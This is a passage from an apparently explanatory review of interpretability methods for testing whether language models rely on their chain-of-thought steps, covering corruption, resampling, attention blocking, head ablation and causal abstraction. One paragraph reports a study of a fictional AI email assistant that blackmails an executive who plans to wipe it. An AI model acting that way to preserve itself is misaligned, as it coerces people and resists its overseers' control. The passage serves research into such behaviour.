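On problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable, even when there were 31 steps. Liang and Pan attribute this to steps that discard information about earlier values. For example, multiplying by an input of 10 and dividing by 50 can only leave a remainder of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so 50 possible earlier values are reduced to five. After enough such steps, the early inputs hardly matter, so a model may not need to carry out all 31 steps of a problem to answer it. When they divided by a prime number such as 41 instead, no step lost any information.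 Accuracy then dropped sharply, and the intermediate values were no longer readable.

Li, Bai and colleagues (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026) tested Coconut and CODI on larger models and more ordinary questions. They set one vector step at a time to zero and counted how often the answer changed. On school maths problems, several models changed 10–20% of their answers or more, while on common-sense questions the figure was mostly below 10%. Changing one step often affected steps much further on more than it affected the next step, whereas in written reasoning, effects mostly passed from each step to the next.

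These results show that some steps matter more than others, but not what any step contains, because the researchers counted any change in the answer and had no specific new answer to predict. Li and colleagues found that models often had the right answer to common-sense questions after only a few steps. But they counted a question as solved once the answer was first right, even if it later became wrong, so their curves can never fall, and they include lucky guesses.

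### What a stronger readout must show

For the question about the web-spinning animal, the readout should show "spider" at an earlier layer than "8". This order should hold even when the question describes the animal in other words.

Swapping in an ant should change the answer to 6, but swapping in a scorpion, which also has eight legs, should leave it at 8. If the scorpion swap often changed the number, the edit would be altering more than the animal. Neither swap should affect answers to questions that don't depend on the animal, such as which language the text is in.

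To rule out a shortcut, a researcher needs questions whose parts did not appear together in the training text. She can guarantee this for a model like the one Zhang and colleagues trained, but rarely for a commercial model. With a commercial model, she can instead remove the linking entity from the model's internal representations and see whether it still answers correctly. If it does, either the model has another way to reach the answer or she has not removed every copy of the entity.

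The readout must also predict failures on new questions. If the first step failed, the linking entity should be missing or wrong, and restoring it should correct the answer. In the failures that Zhang and Brauer studied, the early steps seem to have worked and the next step failed, so a readout that tracks only the linking entity would miss them. If a model were right equally often with and without the entity, the entity could not explain which questions the model gets wrong.

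## Changing the written steps and watching what follows

When a model writes out its reasoning, a researcher can change an intermediate step in the text and see what the model writes next, without having to search for that step in the activations. Researchers often use such tests to decide whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it describes the process that produced the answer. But they can change a chain in several ways, and each answers a different causal question.

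### Corrupting, resampling and blocking

Suppose a model is adding 111 and 435, and has written "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". A researcher who wants to know whether the 511 matters has three options:

- She can corrupt or delete it, for example by changing 511 to 611, and let the model continue. This tests whether the model's next words depend on the step when the step is wrong or missing.
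- She can resample the chain by cutting it off just before the step and having the model write the rest again, many times. This tests how the answer depends on the model writing that step rather than something else it might have written there.
- She can block attention to the step, so that later tokens can't read it although the text stays the same. This tests how much they depend on reading the step directly, rather than through the text in between.

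Early tests mostly involved corrupting the written steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted a mistake into a model's chain of thought, had the model rewrite the rest and checked whether the answer changed. They found that smaller models were often more faithful than larger ones, and that models were less faithful on easier addition problems.

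A changed answer doesn't always mean the model was using the step, though. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change a model's behaviour, so the raw share of changed answers greatly overstated its reliance on the content. After a comparison with neutral filler text, a modest dependence on the content remained. The test can also understate reliance, because a model may repair the damage and return to its original answer.

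### Which sentences change the outcome

Resampling avoids planting mistakes, because the model writes all the alternatives itself. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling to find the sentences that most affect a chain's final answer. They chose ten hard maths problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one chain with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

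To measure the importance of a sentence S, they kept the text before it and had the model write the rest 100 times. Each continuation starts with a new sentence T in place of S. Since T often means much the same as S, they used a separate model that turns sentences into vectors, and kept only the continuations where the cosine similarity between T and S was below 0.8. They then compared the final answers A′ in these continuations with the answers A in 100 continuations that kept S:

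importance(S) = D_KL[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is the sum of p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)) over all possible answers a, where p is the distribution without S and q is the distribution with it. Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of the continuations with S and 30% of those without it, and answers 20 in the rest. The importance of S is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. It would be zero if S made no difference. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a sentence helped or did harm.

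One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrived at 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three digits, so the right answer is 19. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled this chain, accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model started converting the number to decimal instead. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence would not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

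The two measures also differ more generally in which kinds of sentences they rank highest. Forced answers shifted most after calculations. In resampling, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking, mattered most, while calculations and recalled facts mattered less. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern.

Calculations may still be essential to the answer. Once a model has decided to convert a number, it will probably do the conversion in nearly every continuation, so resampling can't show what would happen without it. The method finds points where the chain could have gone differently, which are not always the steps the answer depends on. It may also be bad at finding arithmetic errors. "187 − 98 = 89" and "187 − 98 = 99" would probably count as similar sentences, so the comparison would leave out the continuations where the model got a different number.

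Bogdan and colleagues also measured how a sentence affects a particular later sentence F:

importance(S → F) = P(F appears | S kept) − P(F appears | S replaced by a different sentence)

F counts as appearing if the continuation contains a sentence similar enough to it. In one example, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It counted 187 fours, one too few, and 98 eights. The sentence subtracting these counts to get 89 made "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" 24 percentage points more likely. That sentence in turn made each of five later checking sentences 25 to 32 points more likely. The chain still ended with a wrong answer, and although these scores can show what triggered the checks, they can't show why the checks didn't catch the missing 4.

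Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including effects that pass through other sentences. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to one sentence at a time in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions for later tokens changed. In the binary-digit chain, this linked the decision to recheck the 20 to the sentence stating that the two answers disagreed, and linked that sentence to the model's later return to the disagreement.

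Across the 20 chains, the blocking and resampling scores correlated at .20 on average, or .34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different effects. Still, correlations this low are weak support for using one method to confirm the other. Blocking also produces off-distribution activations, since the model never has to skip a sentence in ordinary use.

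### When a deleted idea comes back

When a sentence is deleted, the model may restate its idea a few sentences later, which makes the idea look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, a follow-up by the same group, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled until the idea no longer reappeared. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds this takes. They then recalculated the sentence's importance using only continuations in which nothing similar reappeared.

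Macar and colleagues applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly affected whether the model blackmailed him. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The original measure had shown little difference between these kinds of sentence. They do not conclude that self-preservation plays no part, because a model's activations might contain motives that its text doesn't reveal.

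They also compared planted sentences with ones the model wrote itself. To introduce a doubt about blackmail, they either inserted a sentence from elsewhere or resampled until the model produced a doubt at that point. Planted sentences had little effect on the outcome, while resampled ones eliminated the blackmail in some cases. Tests that use planted text may therefore understate how much a model relies on its reasoning. But the two kinds of sentence matched only in general meaning, and a doubt the model wrote for that context may have been more specific, which could explain part of the difference.

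Their experiment with misleading hints suggests that a wrong answer need not come from a single step. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, and selected 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of each chain and let the model finish. The more of the chain they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

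### An altered digit in an addition

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a master's project at Brown University, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested whether corrupting a step changes how a model uses it. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on sums of two three-digit numbers. Because the model's own chains varied in format, the researchers constructed 256 chains with identical wording and different numbers. Each chain adds the hundreds, tens and units of the second number in turn, as in the example with 111 and 435, and then repeats the total twice: "So the sum is 546. In final, output only '546'."

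In their first experiment, they changed one number and looked only at the next result the model produced. For example, if the second 511 is changed to 611, a model that follows the text should write 611 + 30 = 641. The model gave the predicted number in 39.3% of cases, averaged over five steps. Even when it only had to copy the total into "So the sum is", it followed the altered number about half the time and otherwise gave the original total.

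Kang and colleagues conclude that in those other cases the model had settled on the total independently of the chain. That would fit the evidence that probes can read answers early, but the result doesn't establish it, because the text still contained "541 + 5" and the model could have done that addition again.

They next let the model continue freely after the edit. Two annotators labelled 60 continuations, from five addition problems with 12 edits each, and another language model labelled all 3,072:

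| What the model did | Annotators | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a step that made up for the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Reasoned with the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one added-step case, the model turned an altered line into 252 + 500 − 325, which gives the right total of 427. It seems to have worked backwards from an answer it already had. The open corrections are harder to interpret, because the model may have checked the addition, or it may have already had the total and detected that the altered number didn't fit.

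### Does the edit change the method?

Kang and colleagues suspected that the model normally uses the written numbers but stops when it detects an edit. They tested this on the step that adds the tens. They left the 511 in the text and patched in the activation from another problem's chain, one layer at a time. Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the predicted number, while patches in earlier and later layers mostly left the result unchanged.

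They take this to mean that the early layers check the number for inconsistencies, so a patch after those layers bypasses the check and can still affect the result. Patches after layer 19 fail, probably because later positions have already read the number.

The main evidence comes from freezing the model's attention. Kang and colleagues recorded its attention patterns on 20 other addition problems, with nothing altered. They then changed the number in each of the 256 chains and forced the model to use one of the recorded patterns. As a control, they repeated this with patterns recorded from chains in which they had altered the same step.

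| Attention while reading the altered chain | Share of predicted numbers |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 21.1% |
| Frozen, from unaltered chains | 73.3% |
| Frozen, from altered chains | 14.7% |

The control did not raise the share, so freezing alone does not explain why the model followed the altered number. The attention pattern therefore matters, and altering a number seems to change that pattern in a way that helps the model keep its original result. If so, the alteration itself causes the model's apparent independence from the written step. A researcher who saw only the 21.1% would conclude that the model rarely uses the written number, although it may depend on that number whenever the chain is intact.

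The evidence for other steps is less clear. With attention frozen, the model often wrote seemingly random numbers when adding the hundreds. When it copied the total into "So the sum is", it followed the altered number less often with either kind of frozen pattern. Kang and colleagues also looked for the signal that marks a number as suspect. Subtracting a direction linked to backtracking raised the share of predicted numbers from 21.1% to 56.6%, but altered activations did not contain noticeably more of that direction than unaltered ones. They consider this result inconclusive.

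### Ordinary error correction

A model could behave this way without switching methods. Suppose it always compares the two copies of 511 and uses them if they agree. The comparison makes no difference on an intact chain, but when a researcher changes one copy, the same procedure makes the model attend elsewhere. The freezing experiment can't rule this out, because the model's attention would differ between intact and altered chains even with an unchanged procedure.

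Other edits by Kang and colleagues fit this explanation well. The model wrote the predicted number in 9.4% of cases when they changed only the first copy, in 21.1% when they changed only the second, and in 100% when they changed both, even though the chain then contained false statements like 111 + 400 = 611. Disagreement between the copies thus seems to matter more at this step than the wrong addition. Similarly, the answer shown to the user never changed when they altered only the last copy of the total, but it changed in 99.2% of cases when they altered the last two.

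Training could produce such a procedure without any ability to recognise tampering. People make slips in writing and correct them, and a model that predicts their text well has to learn which number to use. Changing a single copy mostly tests how the model handles a contradiction, whether it switches methods or follows one procedure throughout. The test gives little evidence of how much the model relies on consistent text.

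These results come from easy additions and from chains that the researchers wrote mechanically. With other prompts, and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model almost always followed the altered number at some steps and almost never at others, so the even split in the copying step may be specific to one prompt.

### Does a step's influence depend on its position?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted steps at different points in a chain to find out where they matter most. Each time, they also deleted all the later steps and measured the model's confidence in the right answer. Their confidence measure, LD, is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, divided by the typical spread of the model's logits. The share of confidence lost is

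NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|.

A value of 50 means the corruption halved the margin, and a negative value means the margin grew. On school maths problems, the average was about 96 for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On synthetic logic questions, it was 20.6 for Llama, 84.3 for DeepSeek and −52.5 for Gemma.

Gemma answered 99% of the logic questions correctly, and Ye and colleagues conclude that its written reasoning was a rationalisation of an answer it already had. But one of their sample corruptions replaces "Every" with "No", which might push the model towards "False". On questions where "False" is right, that would raise its confidence in the correct answer even if it was using the written reasoning.

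Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon", the step at which corruption does the most damage. They place it 70–85% of the way through the chain and claim that later steps contribute little or even interfere. The horizons they found vary more than that:

| Task | Steps in chain | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
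| Logic questions | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

Only three of the nine fall between 70% and 85%. Two are at the last step, so there are no later steps whose influence could decay.

A bigger problem is that Ye and colleagues also deleted later steps. The model lost nearly all the rest of the chain when they corrupted step 2, but only one more step when they corrupted the second-to-last. A small effect may mean that the model doesn't rely on the corrupted step or, as they acknowledge, that the earlier steps were already enough. Comparing each corrupted chain with a correct one that stops at the same step would help separate the effect of the corruption from that of the deletions. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) cut chains at successive points and found that accuracy rose as more of the chain was kept on two sets of difficult questions. This is evidence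 that longer chains help on those questions, but it doesn't show which steps are responsible.

### Edits that are not mistakes

To measure how much a model normally relies on a step, a researcher needs an edit that changes an intermediate value without making the text wrong. For 111 + 435, she could split 435 into 440 − 5 or 500 − 65. The next sum is 551 or 611, and the answer is 546 either way. If she replaces one split with the other and the model still writes the old sum, it isn't following the edited text.

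Patching the model's activations should give a consistent result. If the model computes with the written sum, copying the activation for 551 into the chain that contains 611 should lead it to write 551 − 65 = 486. On longer problems, the sentences that matter in resampling should also be the ones whose activations change the answer when patched. If a chain's chance of success drops at one sentence, patching in activations from a continuation that avoided the drop should raise it again. Text edits and activation patches may well give different results, however. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026), which tests reliance on the chain layer by layer, reports that some models write plausible reasoning but show little additional internal reliance on it.

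The researcher also has to measure how often the model detects her edits. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited half of the chains they gave to four large open-weight models. The models were at chance at telling which chains were edited, and usually only slightly better when a prompt warned them that someone might have changed their reasoning. When told that a step had changed, they often found an irrelevant inserted step, but located deleted or paraphrased steps in only a few per cent of cases.

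These rates don't show that edits are harmless, because most of the edits did not create a contradiction like Kang's, and a model may change how it processes a number without reporting anything unusual. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) also notes that models tend to say yes when asked whether they detected an edit. Because Napa and colleagues left half the chains unedited, this tendency can't produce a high score, but it could hide some ability to detect edits.

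A better measure is how much more often the model expresses doubt or recalculates without being asked on edited chains than on unedited ones. The researcher should then choose kinds of edit that rarely cause such reactions. She shouldn't just discard the chains where the model reacted, because the remaining ones may be those where it was most likely to follow the text anyway. If the model reacts no more often to edited chains than to unedited ones, and its later steps still ignore the new values, that would count against the claim that it computes with what it writes.

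## Removing and replacing components where the error begins

Editing a chain of thought can show that an answer depends on a wrong step, but not which parts of the network produced that step. To find those parts, a researcher can remove or replace individual components and see whether the mistake disappears. She first has to decide which of the hundreds of tokens in a long response to study.

### The first wrong token

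Most ablation and patching methods measure the probability of a single output word, such as "Austin" after a question about Texas. In a long answer, an intervention that changes one token also changes everything the model writes afterwards, so later words can't be matched to words in the original run. The error also often begins before the final answer. If a model writes "65 − 25 = 30" and then correctly adds 99 to get 129, the components that produced the 129 worked properly, and studying them would not explain the error.

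Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, therefore studied the first wrong token in each response. If x is the problem, r₁ to rₙ are the written steps and y is the answer, the probability of the whole response is a product:

p(r₁, …, rₙ, y | x) = p(r₁ | x) × p(r₂ | x, r₁) × … × p(y | x, r₁, …, rₙ)

Each factor is a prediction from the text so far. That text is correct up to the first wrong token, so a researcher can ask why the model failed to continue it correctly.

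Li and colleagues tested four open models on seven tasks with an adjustable number of steps. The models had to track a coin through a series of flips, join the last letters of words, multiply large numbers, add and subtract long lists of numbers, count objects, and follow two short Python programs. Worked examples in the prompt made the models write their steps in a fixed format, so mistakes were easy to identify. In free-form reasoning, people may disagree about which token is the first mistake.

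Accuracy fell as the problems got longer, and one or two kinds of mistake accounted for most of the failures. In the longest version of the coin task, the prompt lists 50 events in which a named person either flips the coin or doesn't. Qwen2.5-7B got 46.2% of these problems right, and 78.6% of its errors were wrong names, such as "Alexander" when the next person on the list was Matthew. The model seems to have lost its place in the list far more often than it lost track of the coin. When it multiplied by six-digit numbers, 96.3% of its errors were wrong digits or partial results shifted by the wrong number of places. On the coin task, 72.4% of Llama-3-8B's errors came instead from miscopying the coin's final state into the answer.

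A constant error rate of about 1.5% per step would lower accuracy to 46% after 50 steps, so the drop doesn't show that individual steps get harder. Li and colleagues hypothesize that longer problems intensify a competition inside the model between right and wrong predictions.

### Heads that favour the wrong word

To find the components involved, they ablated one attention head at a time. The effect of removing head h on the probability of a token t is

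effect(h, t) = p(t | x) − p(t | x, output of h = 0),

where x now includes the text written so far. Suppose the model gives "Alexander" a probability of 0.7 and "Matthew" 0.2, and removing a head changes these to 0.1 and 0.8. The head's effect is 0.6 on the wrong name and −0.6 on the right one.

Li and colleagues took ten wrong and ten right predictions of names in the coin task and removed each of Qwen2.5-7B's 784 heads in turn, at every token position. Removing some of them, mostly in the first layer, reduced the probability of the model's original prediction to almost zero, whether it was right or wrong. Apart from these "basic" heads, the heads that most supported wrong names were almost entirely different from those that most supported right names. Removing any one of four heads raised the average probability of the right name by about 0.6. Li and colleagues call the heads that support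 wrong predictions "erroneous processing heads".

They also applied the logit lens to two heads in later layers that contribute directly to the predicted name. On average, the wrong name ranked between second and third in the readout and the right name between fourth and fifth. After they removed an erroneous processing head, the right name became stronger. They conclude that the model has a working mechanism for finding the right name, which the erroneous heads suppress.

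The repairs also worked on new examples, which matters because ten examples are few for choosing among 784 heads. Li and colleagues collected another 100 wrong and 300 right predictions for each of two tasks, the coin problems and multiplication. Removing a single head corrected many of the wrong predictions and left most of the right ones unchanged.

### Correcting errors as the model writes

They turned this into a correction method. For each model, they listed eight to ten heads that together covered the main kinds of error on five of the tasks. They then trained a small language model to read the text so far and predict which head to remove. The method acts only when the original model is uncertain about the next token, meaning that the entropy of its predicted distribution, −Σ p(t) log p(t), is above 0.3. It then removes each of the three most promising heads separately and takes a majority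 vote on the next token.

Li and colleagues also tested a version with perfect error detection, which knows where each error occurs. Average accuracy over the seven tasks was:

| Model | No correction | Correction method | With perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

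The gain of 6.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B is the largest of the four. Perfect detection helps a lot, but it requires knowing the correct solution, so nobody could use it on a new problem. Even when the method was given the exact locations of the errors, Llama-3-8B got none of the multiplication problems right.

The entropy threshold probably explains much of the gap between the last two columns. In 100 of Qwen2.5-7B's errors on the coin task, the average entropy at the wrong token was 0.097. Since entropy can't be negative, at most 32 of those errors could have exceeded the threshold of 0.3. A model that gives one token 98% and another 2% has an entropy of about 0.1, so Qwen2.5-7B often gave the wrong name a very high probability.

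On the two tasks that Li and colleagues left out of the selector's training, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 52.0% to 56.0% and from 41.1% to 46.0%, but Llama-3-8B got slightly worse on one. On longer school maths problems, which were also new to the selector, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.4 for Phi-3. The method also raised the average accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, from 60.1% to 64.5%.

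### Does a repair identify the cause?

When two words have similar probabilities, many small disturbances could change which one is more likely. So if removing a head corrects the error, that head may have contributed to the wrong word without being the reason the model went wrong.

The scan of all 784 heads is some evidence against this, because only a few had a large effect. The ten heads whose removal most raised the probability of the right name were the same ten that Li and colleagues had identified as supporting the wrong name. But this agreement is partly due to arithmetic. Probabilities add up to one, so when the wrong name loses probability, other words must gain it, and the right name was usually one of the most likely alternatives.

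In one of two controls for the correction method, Li and colleagues chose the head at random instead of using the trained selector. Accuracy was lower on all three tasks they tested, which supports using the selector. However, the random choice seems to have come from the same short list of heads. If so, the control doesn't show that heads outside the list would do worse.

In the other control, they left the network intact, ruled out the token it had chosen and sampled another. This helped slightly on the coin task but did substantial harm on multiplication and one of the programming tasks. However, the comparison is biased towards ablation. When the detector flags a token that was already right, resampling has to replace it with a wrong one, while removing a head may leave it unchanged.

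A fairer comparison would take a majority vote over three samples from the intact model. The models sampled their tokens at random, so some errors may have been unlucky draws that a vote would correct. Unlucky draws can't explain all the repairs, because if removing a head raises the right name's probability by 0.6, that probability was at most 0.4 before the removal.

The heads on Qwen2.5-7B's list give more reason to doubt the explanation. Five of the eight are in the first layer, where a head has access only to the tokens themselves, not to the results of earlier layers. Such a head could respond to a repeated name, for example, but it can't be where the model keeps track of its place through several stages of computation. Two of the eight are also among the basic heads that the model needed for any prediction on the coin task. Li and colleagues removed one of these two, in the fourth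 layer, to repair errors in multiplication. The same head can therefore support errors in one task and be essential in another, so calling it an error head without naming the task is misleading.

When Li and colleagues prepared the selector's training data, they found that all but a small share of the errors could be repaired by at least one head on the list, and they discarded the rest. Either the listed heads are involved in nearly all of the repaired errors, or these errors are so fragile that one of eight or so disturbances will usually fix them. Testing equally long lists of random heads from the same layers would help decide between these explanations.

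### Failures that appear after rewording

*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) studies failures that begin with the wording of the problem. The researchers took 677 school maths problems and changed either the characters' names or how the numbers were written, for example turning "$5" into "5 dollars". They looked for pairs in which a model solved the original but failed on the reworded version, and found more of these when they changed the number format than when they changed names. They did not count changes from wrong to right, so the rates don't show how much harder rewording made the problems overall.

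For 60 of these failures per model, they patched activations from the successful run into the failed one, a layer at a time. In a separate test, they removed the attention output or the MLP output of one layer. They counted a failure as repaired if the intervention worked at any layer:

| Model | Pairs that changed from right to wrong | Repaired by patching | Repaired by removing an MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
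| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the three models fail in different ways. They call Llama's failures localised, Mistral's distributed and Qwen's entangled, meaning that Qwen's failures depend on many layers and especially on the MLPs.

In Qwen, however, patching in activations from a successful run repaired none of the failures, while deleting an MLP's output repaired almost half. This is odd because if one layer's MLP had caused a failure, restoring the activations it affects should usually have helped too. Some of the deletions may have worked by chance, since there were 28 layers to try and success at any one of them was enough. Han and colleagues don't compare the deletions with random disturbances of the same size, which would show how often chance repairs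 occur.

The failed patches may also have a simpler explanation than entanglement. Rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars" can change the number of tokens, so positions in the two prompts may not line up. Han and colleagues also focused on the answer token, and they acknowledge that rewording may take effect at earlier reasoning steps. If the model has already written a wrong step, restoring one layer's activations at the answer leaves that step in the text. The three models might then differ partly because their errors begin in different places. Analyzing the first wrong token could test this.

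They also tried more general repairs, including a correction vector, which is the average difference between activations on the original and reworded problems. It repaired 12.2% of Llama's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. They take this as support for their three categories, since the localised failures were easiest to repair. But each category contains only one model, so any other difference between the models could explain the order. Even for Llama, the vector repaired far fewer failures than the patches did. The successful patches used activations from the same problem and could work at a different layer each time, so they don't show that Llama's failures share one location or cause.

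Li and colleagues could often repair Qwen2.5-7B's errors by removing one head, while Han and colleagues found no layer where patching worked in the same model. The results are compatible because the failures, the positions and the interventions all differ. Whether a failure counts as localised therefore depends on the experiment as much as on the model.

### Replacing several heads at once

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) found that patching single heads was not enough. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, 32 simple maths word problems and compared runs in which it wrote out its reasoning with runs in which it answered directly. The study therefore concerns what written reasoning adds rather than why a particular answer is wrong.

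Dura and colleagues took each head's output at each token of the written reasoning and patched it into the direct run, just after the words "The answer is". No single head changed the output much. They then grouped the tokens by part of speech, such as nouns or numbers, chose the three most effective heads for each group, and patched all the chosen heads together. They measured the result with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the patched run's predictions and those of the run with written reasoning, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 0.69. The patches reduced the divergence from 0.39 to 0.24 on average.

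Patches from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce the improvement, so not every disturbance moves the predictions in this direction. But random vectors are unlike anything the model normally produces, which makes them a weaker control than patches from other problems. A lower divergence also doesn't mean a better answer, since the runs with written reasoning were wrong on 11 of the 32 problems.

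When Dura and colleagues removed the chosen heads while the model wrote out its reasoning, accuracy fell from 65.6% to zero. Removing the same number of random heads reduced it to 37.5%, and removing heads selected for their response to random activations reduced it to 12.5% (four of 32 problems). Much of the damage may therefore come from removing heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. In some of the failed runs, the model left out "The answer is" or mixed in material from the worked example, so the chosen heads do more than calculate.

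### Single connections, positions and combinations

Removing a whole head affects everything that uses its output. *Path patching* changes only what one component sends to another. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can subtract the sender's contribution from the receiver's input, add the contribution the sender made in another run, and leave the input to every other component unchanged. In the coin task, she could use this to test whether an early head affects the name through one particular later head. Darade and Thorat did a coarser version of this when they swapped what the output positions read from the D token.

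A researcher can also restrict the intervention to one token position, which attention patterns may help to choose. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found heads in the middle layers of three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models that follow the written reasoning closely while the model writes its final answer. In one failed solution, attention in these heads showed the source of the error more clearly than attention averaged over all heads. Attention alone doesn't show that the answer depends on those tokens, so Zhang and colleagues also patched activations at key reasoning tokens, which could reverse the answer.

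Sometimes she has to change several components together. If two heads both supply the wrong name, testing them separately could wrongly clear both.

All of these options multiply the number of tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, they are roughly:

| What the researcher changes | Number of tests per error |
|---|---|
| One head at all positions | 784 |
| One connection from a head to a head in a later layer | 296,352 |
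| Two heads together | 306,936 |
| One head at one of 500 positions | 392,000 |

If 1% of harmless changes look like repairs by chance, testing single heads gives about eight false leads, and testing connections gives almost 3,000. Computing time grows as well. Dura and colleagues needed about 30 seconds on one graphics card to test every head at one token position in their very small model, so testing a chain of 1,000 tokens would take more than eight hours.

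The practical solution is to test whole layers or heads first, then test connections only among those that matter, using new examples at each stage. This can miss components that matter only in combination, and a search on different examples may return a different circuit.

### Breaking a correct run and repairing a wrong one

Suppose a model wrongly writes "Alexander" after one prompt and correctly writes "Matthew" after a closely matched one. If a head causes the error, patching its output from the failed run into the correct run should make the model write "Alexander", and the reverse patch should make it write "Matthew". The prompts must differ somewhere, because identical prompts produce identical activations, and any difference in the next word would then come from random sampling.

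The researcher should compare these effects with those of random heads that are from the same layers and have outputs of similar size. If she tries eight heads on each error and counts the error as repaired if any of them works, she should also try eight random heads on each error. She should also compare the repairs with a majority vote over samples from the intact model, and measure how often each method changes a correct token to a wrong one.

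She then has to test the same heads on new tasks and longer problems. For example, she could choose them using coin problems with 10 to 30 flips, then test them on problems with 50 flips and on lists unrelated to coins. If the heads make the model lose its place, removing them should reduce skipped and repeated items in all of these tests, but should not correct mistakes in turning the coin over. If removing random heads corrects the errors equally often, or if inserting the chosen heads' outputs into a correct run never causes the error, she has shown that the intervention disturbs the model's predictions, but not that these heads caused the errors.

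## Testing a whole proposed algorithm by swapping its intermediate values

Removing a head can show that it contributes to an error, but not what it computes. A researcher who suspects a particular algorithm can run a more demanding test. She names the algorithm's intermediate variables, matches each one to a part of the network, and swaps the contents of those parts between runs. She then makes the same swaps in the algorithm and compares its answers with the network's. If they agree for every swap, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, a simpler description that predicts both its ordinary answers and the effects of interventions. Geiger and colleagues set out this method in 2021, in the paper that also contains the adding network with an idle unit.

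### Which algorithms predict 12

Suppose a network adds three digits a, b and c. A researcher hypothesizes that it first computes the partial sum S = a + b and then S + c, and that a certain location in the network holds S. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), and copies that location's contents from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, this changes S to 9, so the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a result predicted in advance.

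Neither problem has 12 as its right answer, but other algorithms predict 12 as well. The table shows the answer after the swap for two choices of the second run:

| What the location holds | Second run (4, 5, 6) | Second run (2, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 9 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 10 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |
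| a and b, not yet added | 12 | 10 |

Swapping the intermediate sum from (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) gives 12 whichever two numbers the network adds first, because each number in (4, 5, 6) is three more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3). Using (2, 5, 9) in place of (4, 5, 6) gives a different answer for each of the three possible first pairs.

The last row is harder to rule out. If the location stores a and b separately and the network adds all three numbers later, the swap gives the answer the hypothesis predicts for every pair of inputs. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher has to look for a part of the location that holds only a. If she can swap just that part, taking a = 2 from the second run, the answer becomes 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, and the network has not yet added a and b at that point.

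A complete test covers every pair of inputs, which is a million pairs for three digits, and includes the same kind of swap for the location that holds c.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks rarely agree with an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report the share of swaps on which they agree. This is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For n pairs of a base run and a source run,

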